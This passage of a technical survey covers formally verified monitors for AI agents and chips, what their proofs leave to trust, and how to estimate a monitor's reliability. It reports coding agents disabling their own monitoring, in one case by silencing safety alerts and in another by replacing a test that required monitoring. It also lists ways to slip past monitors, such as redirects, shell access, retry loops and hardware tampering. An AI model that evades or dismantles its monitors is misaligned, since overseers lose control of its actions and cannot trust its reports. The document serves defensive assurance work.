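An equivalence check shows that the netlist matches the RTL, but both may use an 8-bit counter where the specification does not. Lööw and Myreen also object that the checking tool has its own built-in definition of Verilog, with no link to the formal one used in their proofs, so nobody can rigorously combine the check's result with those proofs.

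### Salt

One recent project uses both methods in a single chip design. In *Salt*, a researcher with a background in formal methods spent five weeks directing AI agents, which produced a verified compiler, a small operating program and a chip design containing a RISC-V processor and a data switch. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, states how the agents checked each link in the hardware:

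| Link | What it covers | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | specification to the design files generated from Lean | Lean's kernel |
| 2 | generated files to the Verilog that the chip tools read | SAT solver, through the open-source tool Yosys |
| 3 | described only as "the synthesis miter" | equivalence check |
| 4 | that Verilog to the synthesised netlist | SAT solver, through Yosys |

Different agents built the three checkers, which disagreed twice before the agents reconciled them. Hickey argues that links 2 and 4 had to use a SAT solver because, as of 11 August 2026, nobody had publicly released a general tool for importing Verilog into Lean. Lyu and colleagues had described such a tool by then, though that doesn't mean they had released it. In any case, an unverified importer would have replaced one program that had to be trusted with another.

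In the design that Hickey first submitted for manufacture, on 10 August, most of the flip-flops (614 of 902) came from RTL that AI agents had written directly. The other 288, or 31.9%, came from sources that Lean had checked. At the RTL stage, Lean-checked sources accounted for 352 of 966 flip-flops, but synthesis later removed a block that the design had switched off.

Hickey then revised the design, which now has 1,468 flip-flops. There is no official figure for the share in blocks generated from Lean, because the tracing tool has not yet processed the new layout. According to a caption to a picture of that layout, those blocks contain 288 flip-flops, which would be about 20%. They do arithmetic and move data. Agents wrote the processor core, so a software monitor running on this chip would depend on RTL that did not come from a proved source.

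Hickey's achievement is the speed of the work. Specialists spent years on VIPER's proofs without finishing them, whereas Hickey worked on a proof chain during evenings and weekends, and the paper lists its gaps. The chip does not exist yet, and the manufacturer expects to deliver it in May 2027.

### What a current proof leaves to trust

Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, show how far hardware proofs have come since VIPER. They verified a processor that works on several instructions at once, predicts the outcome of branches, and handles interrupts. They also proved that its timing reveals nothing about secret data beyond what a stated policy permits.

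Ordinary refinement does not cover timing, as the ten-minute version of the call monitor showed. Granite's specification includes the clock and requires the number of cycles an operation takes to depend only on public information, though it doesn't fix that number. For example, a multiplier may finish early when one of its inputs is zero, as long as the policy treats that fact as public. For a monitor with a confidential rule, such a guarantee would stop an agent from working out the rule by timing the refusals.

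While working on the proof, Lau and colleagues also found a gap in the policy. When an interrupt occurs, the processor jumps to an address that software has stored in a special register, so anyone who can observe the jump learns something about that address. Earlier work on constant-time software had not accounted for this leak, and they could not complete the proof until they added it to the policy.

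Their trusted computing base consists of:

- about 700 lines that define the instructions and what each may reveal
- the definitions of what an observer can see
- simplified models of the memory and the outside world
- Rocq's kernel
- a 200-line program that prints the circuit as SystemVerilog

The RTL is not on the list, because the proof covers it. If someone also proves that a particular program does not leak its secrets, the 700 lines come off the list too. Lau and colleagues wanted to verify the printing program but knew of no formal description of SystemVerilog that covered enough of the language. Their theorem covers nothing below the RTL, so anyone who builds the processor must also trust the synthesis and layout tools or check their output. Lau and colleagues confirmed that open-source tools could synthesise the design for an FPGA, but they did not test it as part of a working system.

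### Hardware monitors for AI

None of these circuits monitors an AI system. Policy researchers have proposed "hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a component in or beside an AI chip would check or limit how people use the chip. The component could, for example, restrict how many chips work together or record how much computation a training run uses. No such proposal appears to have a published machine-checked proof that covers the circuit design.

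Specifying what the component should measure is harder than verifying it. A limit on "training" needs a definition that a circuit can apply to the data it receives. A counter with a limit is far simpler than Granite's processor, and a small team could probably now verify one down to the RTL and check the netlist against it.

These proposals also have to allow for the possibility that the person with the most reason to defeat the monitor owns the chip and keeps it in a private building for years.

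### Below the RTL

A proof about RTL assumes that every flip-flop is perfect, but real ones have manufacturing defects and wear out. John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, wrote in a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report that VIPER's designers put almost as much effort into guarding against such faults as into getting the design right. They added parity bits, which reveal when a stored bit has changed, and built-in tests. A later version ran in pairs, with circuits that compared the two chips' outputs and stopped both if they differed.

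Suppose two identical monitors each allow 300 calls. If the ninth flip-flop in one monitor's counter were stuck at 0, that monitor would allow call 301 and the other would refuse it, revealing the fault. If both had been designed with 8-bit counters, both would allow the call. Comparing identical chips therefore helps detect independent physical faults but not the design errors they share, which proof can address. To guard against faults in the layout software and the factory, Kershaw's team paid for a second gate-level design in a different technology.

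Deliberate interference is harder to deal with. Someone at the factory could alter the chip's layout. Someone with the finished chip could disturb its power supply during a count so that a carry arrives too late, or measure its power use to learn what it is calculating. Lau and colleagues exclude power measurements and physical access from their guarantee. Sealed cases and tamper sensors can make such attacks harder, but testers have to judge how well they work by trying to break them. An attacker might also defeat the monitor without making the circuit miscount, by cutting the wire that carries its "deny" signal to the network interface.

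## AI agent monitors with machine-checked models, compared

Most agent monitors are software, and in 2026 several groups published software monitors with machine-checked models. Six of these monitors differ widely in how they connect the model to an implementation. For example, the theorems for one are about the actual program that runs the agent, while another has no program to enforce its theorems.

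### Programs generated from verified code

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. Every value can carry a label that marks it as untrusted, secret or both, and anything computed from a labelled value inherits the label. A payment tool can therefore refuse an account number that came from an untrusted web page.

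The main theorem, proved in Lean, is a form of noninterference, meaning that data an observer is not cleared for does not affect what that observer sees. The theorem is about probabilities because language models choose their replies at random. It holds for every program in the language, including code a language model writes during a run, but it does not cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes.

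The interpreter for this language is a Lean function, and Lean runs that same function to operate the agent, so nobody has to rewrite the model in another language. The network call to the language model is outside the proofs. Lean treats it as a fixed but unknown function, and the `implemented_by` annotation substitutes code that sends a web request. The same annotation could reintroduce the wrapping counter into the 300-call monitor, but it is less dangerous here because the theorems hold for any reply. A further theorem connects the interpreter to the language's probabilistic meaning. It assumes that each reply depends only on chance and the current conversation, which would be false if the model provider used earlier conversations to generate replies.

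The tools leave a larger gap. LLMbda has no general way to call outside software, so the tools in its experiments are LLMbda functions that act on a simulated bank account and a few files. Garby and colleagues list this as a limitation. Connecting the agent to a real bank would require an interface that the current theorems do not cover.

Moon and Varshney verified the central loop of PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents. They used Dafny, a programming language whose verifier passes proof obligations to an automatic solver. Their model represents the AI as a procedure with no body that returns a value of type `Action`. The verifier has to allow for every possible value of that type, so the proof does not depend on how the AI was trained or what it is trying to do.

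Their policy has three rules. The agent may read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. The step limit is much like the 300-call cap.

Dafny's compiler turns the verified code into Python. Moon and Varshney trust the compiler and verifier, the policy, the definitions that link the model's states and events to the program's, and a small piece of code that converts the AI's output into an `Action`. When they ran the generated Python on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

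An AI pipeline wrote the specification and proofs. Moon and Varshney hid the code from the step that chose the safety properties, so that the specification wouldn't merely describe the code. When they removed this restriction as an experiment, the pipeline failed on an agent that retrieves documents. The policy template had no field for that agent's effects, so the AI left the nearest field empty. The rule that every recorded event must be permitted was then true because no events were recorded. Dafny accepted the proof and the specification passed all three of the pipeline's quality checks, but the monitor would have checked nothing if deployed.

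### Proved cores inside larger programs

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) is written mostly in Python, but a compiled Lean program makes the security decisions. The Lean program runs throughout the agent's task, stores the security state, and checks each call before Python invokes the tool. Its rules can limit how often the agent does something, restrict which data it may send out, and require that an argument come from a particular operation.

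Some of the theorems are about functions that run live. One establishes that the check on an argument's origin gives the right answer for every recorded history. Others are about separate models of the monitor. The most unusual ones concern changes to a policy. Suppose an agent may delete file B once under its first permission and file A once under its second. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, Agenra uses up the first permission. The wider policy then stops the agent from deleting B, which is legitimate work, and lets it delete A a second time, which it should not be able to do.

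Agenra's checker certifies changes that preserve every permitted sequence of calls. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 test revisions, and the checker certified all 21 that preserved existing workflows and none of the 30 that did not. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on report emails from one to two preserves every existing workflow but also allows a second email.

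The proved Lean core takes little time to run. Median times for tasks of three to five calls were 1.27–3.04 milliseconds with the Lean core and 0.76–1.52 milliseconds with a Python version, excluding a one-time setup of about 22 milliseconds for Lean.

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) describes Mashin, a system for AI workflows whose runtime is written in Elixir. The paper's Rocq development contains 454 theorems with no missing proofs. The central theorem is that every program run through Mashin's governance layer satisfies a property called `gov_safe`, which McCann describes as allowing input and output only under governance authorisation.

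The printed definition of `gov_safe` is weaker than that. It uses a flag that starts false, becomes true at the first governance check whether or not the request is allowed, and stays true. A program that made one check, ignored a refusal and then sent a thousand emails would satisfy it. Mashin's governance layer is stricter, because it checks every request and loops forever after a refusal. A separate theorem states that a refused request causes no input or output. The design may well be sound, but the main theorem alone does not establish the stronger property a reader would expect.

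Mashin connects its model to the running system in two ways. A decision-making kernel extracted from Rocq as OCaml runs inside the Elixir runtime. For the rest, McCann translated the specification by hand into a 148-line reference interpreter and compared it with the runtime on random inputs. The comparison found no disagreements in 70,000 inputs, 10,000 for each of seven properties. Another 36 tests each correspond to a theorem. Only one of the seven properties directly compares decisions to allow or deny a request, so if its inputs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong decisions is about 3 in 10,000, rather than 3 in 70,000.

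On its 188th input, the comparison found a bug: the specification allowed a request to run a command, but the runtime refused it. This happened because one part of the runtime called the required permission `compute.exec`, while the list of permissions contained only `compute.code.execute`. The unit tests had missed the mismatch because each part was consistent on its own. The bug made the monitor too strict, which is safer than too permissive.

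McCann's paper is inconsistent about what the tests covered. McCann describes comparisons with the deployed runtime in the section on testing, but writes in the limitations section that the tests covered a reference interpreter and not the runtime directly. The bug was in the runtime's own list of permissions, so the tests must have reached at least that part of it. McCann also compares this evidence to that for seL4, but seL4's developers proved that their C code refines the specification, which is much stronger evidence than finding no disagreements in random tests.

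### Models without a verified implementation

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) aims to protect an agent's long-term memory. An agent may save a web page that contains hidden instructions and obey them in a later session. PerMIT therefore gives the main model only opaque references to untrusted memories. A second model, which has no tools, can search the text of those memories. The main model can read an untrusted passage only after a person or another AI has confirmed it.

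Lean has checked the single-user core of two theorems. The first states that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is exactly what the user typed or confirmed for that tool. The second is about two runs with the same user input, starting conditions and random choices. If the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both runs, the main model behaves identically, however much the hidden memories differ.

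The first theorem permits more than a user might expect. Once the user has confirmed an account number for the payment tool, the agent can reuse the number with that tool at any time, even for a different purpose.

Both theorems cover executions that conform to PerMIT's memory interface, which the surrounding software has to enforce. Jiang and colleagues explain in prose how the Lean development corresponds to their design. They also assume that labels reflect where data came from, that stored text never changes, and that the gate displays it faithfully. If a programmer accidentally copied untrusted text into an error message that the main model could read, the theorems would still be true of the formal model. Experiments give useful evidence about the software, though not proof. On Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks that lie dormant in memory, no attack succeeded when the agent itself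 or a small verifier model operated the gate.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) is about agents that search for security holes. Such an agent has to attack its client's systems and leave everyone else's alone. A contract lists the permitted targets and actions, the budgets, and the places where the agent may send its findings. In the paper's example, the agent may send a total of 10,000 GET and HEAD requests to subdomains of example.com and may report only to one dashboard.

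Their main theorem states that, whatever the agent proposes, the actions that the monitor allows satisfy the contract. The Lean proof is an induction over the proposed actions, like the one for the 300-call cap. The paper supplies the formal model without an enforcement program, and gives whoever builds one three obligations:

- Every real effect must become a correct event in the model.
- Every event must reach the monitor before the effect happens, and a refusal must prevent it.
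- Each event must list every disclosure of information that the contract is supposed to control.

David and colleagues describe these as "deployment obligations, not mechanized lemmas". The other five systems depend on similar conditions.

The table orders the systems by how directly the running code comes from the proved model, starting with the closest connection.

| System | Prover | What is proved | Running code | What its designers trust |
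|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMbda | Lean | labelled data cannot influence results it should not | the proved interpreter itself | labels on data sources, checks in the tools, assumptions about the model's replies |
| PocketFlow | Dafny | only permitted reads, tool calls and steps, for any AI output | Python generated from verified Dafny | policy and event definitions, Dafny's verifier and compiler, conversion of AI output |
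| Agenra | Lean | selected checks on origin, quotas and approval; safe transfer of workflows to a new policy | live Lean core inside a Python system | Python translation and tool calls, Lean's compiler and runtime, descriptions of tools |
| Mashin | Rocq | no input or output before a governance check; none from a refused request | extracted kernel, with tests of the hand-written runtime | Rocq's kernel and two libraries, the runtime, absence of hidden effects |
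| PerMIT | Lean | untrusted memory reaches sensitive tools only after confirmation | software that must conform to the proved interface | data labels, unchanging storage, the display, decisions at the gate |
| Alignment Contracts | Lean | allowed actions satisfy the contract | none supplied | the future monitor, interception of all effects, the contract |

LLMbda is at the top because the interpreter it runs is the one that was verified, but the order doesn't rank the systems by safety. LLMbda's agent has acted only on a simulated bank. Agenra has checked calls to working databases and local services, though it has much more unverified code around its core.

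### One tool call through Agenra

All six systems rely on the assumptions that every relevant action reaches the monitor, that software correctly translates raw tool calls into events in the machine-checked model, and that the running program is the one people checked. Following a single call through Agenra shows where each assumption is needed.

A user wants an agent to send Alice the public parts of a private report, once. The agent has read the report, used `Sanitize` to select its public fields, and looked up Alice's address in a directory. Agenra has stored these results. The agent refers to the sanitised text as `s` and the address as `a`.

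1. The agent proposes `Send(body=s, recipient=a)`. Because it supplies references instead of text, it can't submit the private report while claiming to send the summary.
2. Python finds the Lean core's identifiers for `s` and `a` and forwards the call.
3. The Lean core retrieves the stored values. It checks that they are public, that `Sanitize` produced the body, that the recipient is the address from the directory, and that both the user's permissions and the application's own limit still allow a send.
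4. If every check passes, the core uses up the one permitted send. It does not restore it if the email later fails.
5. Python calls the mail tool.
6. Python reports the result to the core, which records it before the agent receives a reference to it.

The call may never reach step 1, because an agent that also has a shell can send the email with a command that Agenra never receives. A refusal at step 3 may also have no effect. Agent frameworks often signal a refusal by raising an error, and Shivakumar and colleagues warn that the monitor can't block the call if the framework logs the error and runs the tool anyway.

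Translation happens at steps 2, 5 and 6. Python could attach the wrong identifier to `s`, call the mail tool with different arguments from those the core approved, or report a failed call as a success. The core also relies on a prewritten description of each tool. The description of `Send` lists one effect, a message to the recipient. If the mail tool also copied every message to an archive, the core's check would not cover the copy. Shivakumar and colleagues tested this kind of error by registering a tool with fewer effects than it really had, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion.

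Which program is running matters most at step 3, because Lean's kernel checked definitions but a compiled program gives the verdict. Agenra also includes a Python version of the core for comparison tests, and a compatibility mode that adds checks written in Python. An operator who started the Python version by mistake would probably notice no difference on ordinary calls, but the theorems about the deployed Lean functions would no longer apply.

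### Getting every action to the monitor

Complete mediation is easiest when the agent has a few narrow tools. Moon and Varshney point out that a general tool for running commands reduces their guarantee to whatever that tool permits. The monitor can confirm that the agent used an approved tool, but a single approved command could delete files, open a network connection or start another program. They recommend running the whole agent in a sandbox that restricts it at the operating-system level, in case something gets around the monitor. David and colleagues also require a sandbox for any tool the agent acquires during a task.

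The software around a monitor can also let information get past it. Garby and colleagues found this problem in CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks labels while it runs code written by a language model. When a policy blocks the program, a Python loop outside the tracked part restarts it. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and the loop permits many attempts. In LLMbda, the retry loop is part of the tracked program. The agent first practises on artificial data, where mistakes reveal nothing, and then acts on the real data.

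### Turning tool calls into events

A monitor for the security-testing contract must distinguish GET requests from POST requests. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a monitor in the operating system's kernel can read a request's destination but not its method. David and colleagues therefore place the monitor where it can read requests before they are encrypted, for example in the software that sends them.

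Redirects are another difficulty, because they can get a forbidden request past the monitor. In the paper's example, the agent sends a permitted request to api.example.com, which replies that the page has moved to admin.example-corp.com, a different company's address. Following the redirect takes a second request, which the contract forbids. Many web libraries follow redirects automatically. If the library does this after the monitor has approved the first request, the monitor receives one event for two requests, and the forbidden one goes through.

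Sometimes the translator also has to work out what an action was for. Li and colleagues describe an agent that processes video from a self-driving car. The rules require it to validate an estimate of the camera's motion before using it, but the agent skips this and validates only the final output. Both validations are file checks, so VIGIL has to track which file each one checks. If the translator recorded only "validation completed", even a correct monitor would report that the agent had obeyed the rule.

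Operators can test the translation without knowing anything about the proofs. They can record network traffic and file changes independently of the monitor and look for effects with no matching event. This test would reveal the second request after a redirect, but not an event with the wrong label.

### Reproducible builds and remote attestation

Reproducible builds help an operator find out whether the running monitor came from the source code that people checked. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Several people can build the monitor on separate machines and compare hashes, which are short fingerprints of the files. If the hashes match, a compromised build machine is very unlikely to have added something to one copy.

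Matching hashes don't show that the source code refines the model or that the compiler is correct. Everyone used the same compiler, so a bug or hidden back door in it would give everyone the same wrong file. Agenra's published test program compares the source files with recorded hashes, and a separate step rechecks the Lean proofs. Together these checks connect the proofs to a particular version of the source, but the operator still has to connect that source to the binary.

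Remote attestation is a way to check which binary is running. As the software loads, a protected part of the machine hashes it. The person checking sends a random number, and a chip signs a report containing the hash and that number, using a key that the manufacturer has certified. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. If the hash in the report matches the hash of the reproducible build, the expected binary was loaded on a machine with a genuine chip.

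The report describes the software at the time it was loaded. An attacker could later exploit a memory error, such as the one in Lean's runtime, to change what the program does without changing the reported hash. Anyone who extracts the chip's key can forge reports, which is a particular concern when the machine's owner wants to defeat the monitor.

Attestation also covers only what the operator chose to measure. A hash of Agenra's Lean program leaves out the Python code that forwards calls to it. PocketFlow's monitor is a file that the Python interpreter loads, so a hash of the interpreter does not cover it. The policy needs a hash too, since the same Agenra binary will permit two emails if someone changes the limit from one to two. Hashing the monitor cannot rule out a second route from the agent to the network.

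McCann mentions companion work on cryptographic certificates for workflow code and on signed packages. A signature by itself shows which key approved a file, but not that the file came from particular source code or that the code is correct.

Both methods would work correctly on the 300-call monitor and still miss the fault in its 8-bit counter. Everyone who built the monitor would get the same faulty binary, and attestation would confirm that this binary was running.

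### Rules about the meaning of text

None of these monitors can prove that an email is honest. A theorem about a monitor needs a rule that a program can apply to an event, and nobody has defined "misleading" precisely enough for a program to use.

Events in the Alignment Contracts model don't include the content of messages, so sending a harmless report and sending a stolen password can produce identical events if the destination, method and size are the same. The monitor must give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. Adding the text to the event would let the monitor search for the password, but the agent could evade the search by spelling the password backwards or describing it in a sentence.

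David and colleagues also show that, if tools can be arbitrary programs, no procedure can always determine in advance whether a tool will ever attempt a forbidden action. This matters less for a monitor, which only has to judge each action when the tool attempts it. McCann argues that no ordinary computable program can replace a language model for judging meaning, because a perfect judge would have to solve undecidable problems. But language models are computable too, as McCann acknowledges, so by the same argument they can't be perfect judges either. The proofs leave meaning out for a practical reason instead, which is that nobody can write the specification.

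In the LLMbda experiments, Garby and colleagues ran 1,296 attacks on an agent that handles banking tasks, and two succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with one requesting a different payment. The original file and the replacement are equally untrusted, so labels cannot distinguish them.

The agent could make the payment only because LLMbda lets a program mark untrusted data as trusted. When Garby and colleagues removed this option, the attack failed, but so did legitimate tasks of the same kind. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, when there was no attack, the agent completed 30 of 48 tasks, down from 36.

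A designer can instead leave the question of meaning to a person, another AI or trusted application code, and prove that the monitor enforces the answer. In the Agenra example, that code is `Sanitize`. Agenra's theorems establish that the email's body came from `Sanitize`, but the application's developers must ensure that `Sanitize` removes the secrets. The example's rule also doesn't check what went into `Sanitize`. If the agent passes it text from an attacker, the monitor will let the agent send the result to Alice, although a second origin rule would prevent this.

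PerMIT relies on the gate in the same way. The user sees the exact text, its source and the original request, and must decide whether to trust the text. If a language model decides instead, the attacker can write the text to persuade that model.

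## Estimating confidence in a partly verified monitor

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a monitor with a proved model and unchecked code needs to know how much the unchecked part matters. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a way to estimate this for systems that pair a complex component with a simple one.

The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK, where either of two systems, or channels, could shut down the reactor. The primary channel had about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible that so much code had no faults, so the channel was required to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary channel was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

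### The two-channel bound

Experiments have shown that two programs do not fail independently, because some demands are hard for both. If each fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, the probability that both fail on the same demand is one in a million plus a covariance term that engineers can rarely estimate. The same difficulty arises when one language model monitors another, since the same unusual text may mislead both.

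Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by making a different kind of claim about the simple channel. They call a channel perfect if it will never fail. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. A given program either is perfect or isn't, so they interpret p_B as the share of imperfect programs among those that similar developers might have written for the same job with the same methods.

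The bound takes three steps:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

= p_A × p_B

The first line holds because a perfect B never fails. It is cautious because it treats an imperfect B as failing whenever A does. The second is the definition of conditional probability. The third holds because knowing that B has a fault somewhere doesn't change the probability that A will fail on this particular demand. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explain this with two urns, one holding all possible demands and the other all the programs that might have become B. Drawing a faulty program from one urn doesn't affect which demand is drawn from the other.

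Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar product for systems in which A performs the whole task and B only raises an alarm. An agent with a monitor is such a system. The agent fails by attempting something the rule forbids, and the monitor fails by letting it through.

The bound rests on several assumptions:

- A refusal by the monitor really prevents the action.
- Perfection covers the whole monitor, including the choice of rule. A correct proof is not enough, because the specification may be wrong.
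- The agent's behaviour on a demand does not depend on whether the monitor has a fault.
- Both probabilities are known.

### An illustrative calculation

These figures are invented to show how the bound works. Suppose each session is a demand and an agent tries to exceed the 300-call cap in 1 of every 100 sessions, so p_A = 0.01. An assessor estimates a 1% chance of a fault in the proved specification, such as a wrongly stated rule, and a 20% chance of a fault in the unchecked translation into C. Suppose also that everything else works.

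The chance that at least one of the two faults is present cannot exceed the sum of their chances, so p_B is at most 21%. The bound is 0.01 × 0.21 = 0.0021, or 21 sessions in 10,000.

| Chance of a specification fault | Chance of a translation fault | Chance of imperfection, at most | Bound per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 21% | 0.0021 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 20.1% | 0.00201 |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 0.0002 |

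Making the specification ten times less likely to be wrong lowers the bound by about 4%. Even if the specification were certain to be correct, the bound would fall only to 0.0020. Checking the translation until its share falls to 1% lowers the bound by about 90%.

The figure 0.0021 is an average over the monitors that the assessor thinks possible, and none of them has to have that failure rate. In 10,000 sessions, the agent makes about 100 attempts to exceed the cap. There is at least a 79% chance that the monitor is perfect and stops them all, and up to a 21% chance that it is imperfect and may stop none. The 8-bit counter stops none, so the assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does is correct for that monitor.

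For the same reason, the chance of ever having a breach stays at or below 21%, however many sessions are run. A perfect monitor never fails, so the probability of perfection is a lower limit on the chance of failure-free operation over any period, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

### Choosing the probabilities

Nobody has measured how often hand translations of proved models contain faults, and defect counts from verified projects cannot be used to estimate the rate because those projects are not a random sample. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing probabilities of imperfection when they wrote. The 20% figure is therefore a judgement, though an assessor can still compare the sources of doubt.

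In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) ranks three concerns from experience. Errors in writing the formal specification come first, then gaps in what the proofs cover, with bugs in the proof tools a distant third. Rushby thinks the most significant gap is usually the step from the most detailed verified specification to the source code. For a total probability of error of about 1 in 10,000, Rushby would allot most of it to the first two concerns and about 1 in 100,000 to the tools.

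That ranking assumes fairly comprehensive verification. If nobody has checked the translation, it can easily become the largest source of doubt, as in the example. Rushby recommends generating tests from the lowest-level formal specification and running them on the real platform. For the repaired 300-call monitor, testing all 301 reachable counts would remove almost all doubt about the translation.

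Random tests are weaker evidence that a larger monitor is perfect. The 3/N rule gives an upper bound on its failure rate, but a program with a tiny failure rate would probably pass the same tests as a perfect one. Zhao and colleagues report that, under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with an assessor's limited prior beliefs, even an infinite run of successful tests would not raise confidence in perfection.

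They therefore propose a weaker claim, quasi-perfection, meaning a failure probability below some very small ε. If p_B now stands for the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B. A nuclear protection system might face 100 demands in its lifetime, and ε = 0.0001 would give it about a 99% chance of handling them all. A busy gateway would need a far smaller ε, because it may handle 100 demands in a second.

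A failure in final testing has the opposite effect, because it proves that the monitor is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby hold that developers must then replace the whole channel rather than patch it and keep the old estimate.

### When the two probabilities are uncertain and related

An assessor has only beliefs about p_A and p_B, and those beliefs may depend on each other. For example, if the agent keeps breaking a rule in tests, the assessor may suspect that the rule is confusing and that the monitor's developers misunderstood it too.

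Suppose, again for illustration, that the rule is equally likely to be clear or confusing:

| Rule | p_A | p_B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.00004 |
| Confusing | 0.018 | 0.40 | 0.00720 |
| Average | 0.010 | 0.21 | 0.00362 |

The averages of p_A and p_B are unchanged, but the bound is the average of their products, 0.0036, not the product of their averages, 0.0021.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that such a connection can arise only from something the channels share, such as a sensor or a misread requirement. They assign a probability C to all such causes together and assume that the system is certain to fail if any is present. The bound becomes approximately C + P_A × P_B, where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates. With C = 0.001, the bound in the 300-call example is 0.0031 with the unchecked translation and 0.0012 with the checked one. Checking the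 translation still lowers the bound, but the shared causes then account for most of what remains.

For well-engineered safety systems, they suggest C = 10⁻⁵, based on limits that British nuclear assessors place on such claims. With 10⁻³ for the complex channel and 10⁻² for the simple one, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and C contributes half of it.

C is hard to estimate, so *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) derives bounds that need no assumption about how the beliefs are related. A companion result allows assessors to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". For example, an assessor who is 95% sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

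The other 15% matters a lot if the assessor wants an average failure probability. In one of Littlewood and Povyakalo's examples, the assessor is 95% sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% sure that p_B is below 10⁻². The bound on the average is about 0.05, because in the worst case the system always fails in the 5% of cases where both beliefs are wrong. The bound is lower if the assessor can rule out very high failure probabilities altogether.

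### When someone searches for the fault

The third step of the derivation fails if an attacker, or the agent itself, looks for a fault in the monitor and exploits it. The agent then breaks the rule more often when the monitor is imperfect, so P(A fails | B is imperfect) is larger than p_A.

Suppose the searcher has a 50% chance of finding a fault if one exists, and afterwards exploits it in every session. With the unchecked translation, the bound rises from 0.0021 to

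0.21 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.106.

If the searcher always succeeds, the limit rises to 0.21, the probability of imperfection itself, and the agent's good behaviour in tests does nothing to lower it. Checking the translation still reduces the limit to 0.02, so the check is more valuable against an attacker than the ordinary bound suggests. Rushby notes that people doing security testing deliberately attack the assumptions behind a proof because these are the most attractive targets.

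An agent can also tamper with the monitor. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases inside OpenAI, neither involving an attack. In one, an agent had instructions not to post messages, and its subagent emptied the recipient lists for safety alerts, so the monitor kept recording findings that nobody received. In the other, agents moving code removed the monitor and replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. Flawless monitor code would not have prevented either failure, so an estimate of p_B for the code alone is useful only if the agent cannot change the monitor or its settings.

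### Counting false alarms

A monitor that refuses every call never misses a violation. Littlewood and Rushby therefore count unnecessary alarms separately and give the monitor a second probability of imperfection for them. A version of the call monitor that refuses everything after call 255 always prevents a 301st call, but it is imperfect in this second sense because it also refuses legitimate calls.

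Leaving out shared mechanisms, the total risk per unit of time is at most

c₁ × F_A × P_B1 + c₂ × F_B2 × P_B2.

Here c₁ is the harm from a missed violation, F_A is the rate at which the agent commits violations, and P_B1 is the probability that the monitor can miss one. Similarly, c₂ is the harm from a false alarm, P_B2 is the probability that the monitor can raise one, and F_B2 is the rate at which it does so if it can. The false-alarm term does not depend on F_A, so a monitor for a well-behaved agent can easily cause more harm through false alarms than it prevents.

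In 1997, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and was in fact rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instruments while they were trying to recover. It did what its designers had specified, so proving that its code met the specification would not have prevented the reset.

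### What certification requires

Aviation authorities require failure rates as low as one in a billion per flight hour for some functions, far below what testing can measure, so they ask for evidence of correctness instead. The DO-178B guidelines for aircraft software list 28 objectives at Level D and 66 at Level A, the strictest level. A companion guideline, ARP4754, suggests that a system can achieve Level A with a Level C main channel and a Level A monitor. Littlewood and Rushby offer their analysis as a mathematical basis for such pairings.

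DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, relies on DO-330 for qualifying software tools. A tool needs qualification if a team uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required step without verifying its output. An unchecked code generator for a Level A monitor needs the highest qualification level, with requirements similar to those for Level A software, because it can introduce errors into the product. A checking tool can only miss errors, so its qualification is less demanding. This favours translation validation, since a team can qualify the checker instead of the generator.

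If the team translates the model by hand, there is no translation tool to qualify. The team has to review the source code against the design and test the program against its requirements. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome on its own. The 8-bit counter would fail even the much weaker requirement that tests reach every statement, because no test can reach `return DENY`.

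DO-333 lets formal analysis replace some reviews and tests. The team must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning and justify the method's soundness and every assumption. Credit depends on what the team analysed, so a proof about `step` earns credit only for the design. To replace tests on the binary with proofs about the source code, the team must also show that compilation preserves the proved properties. Some tests on the target computer remain necessary.

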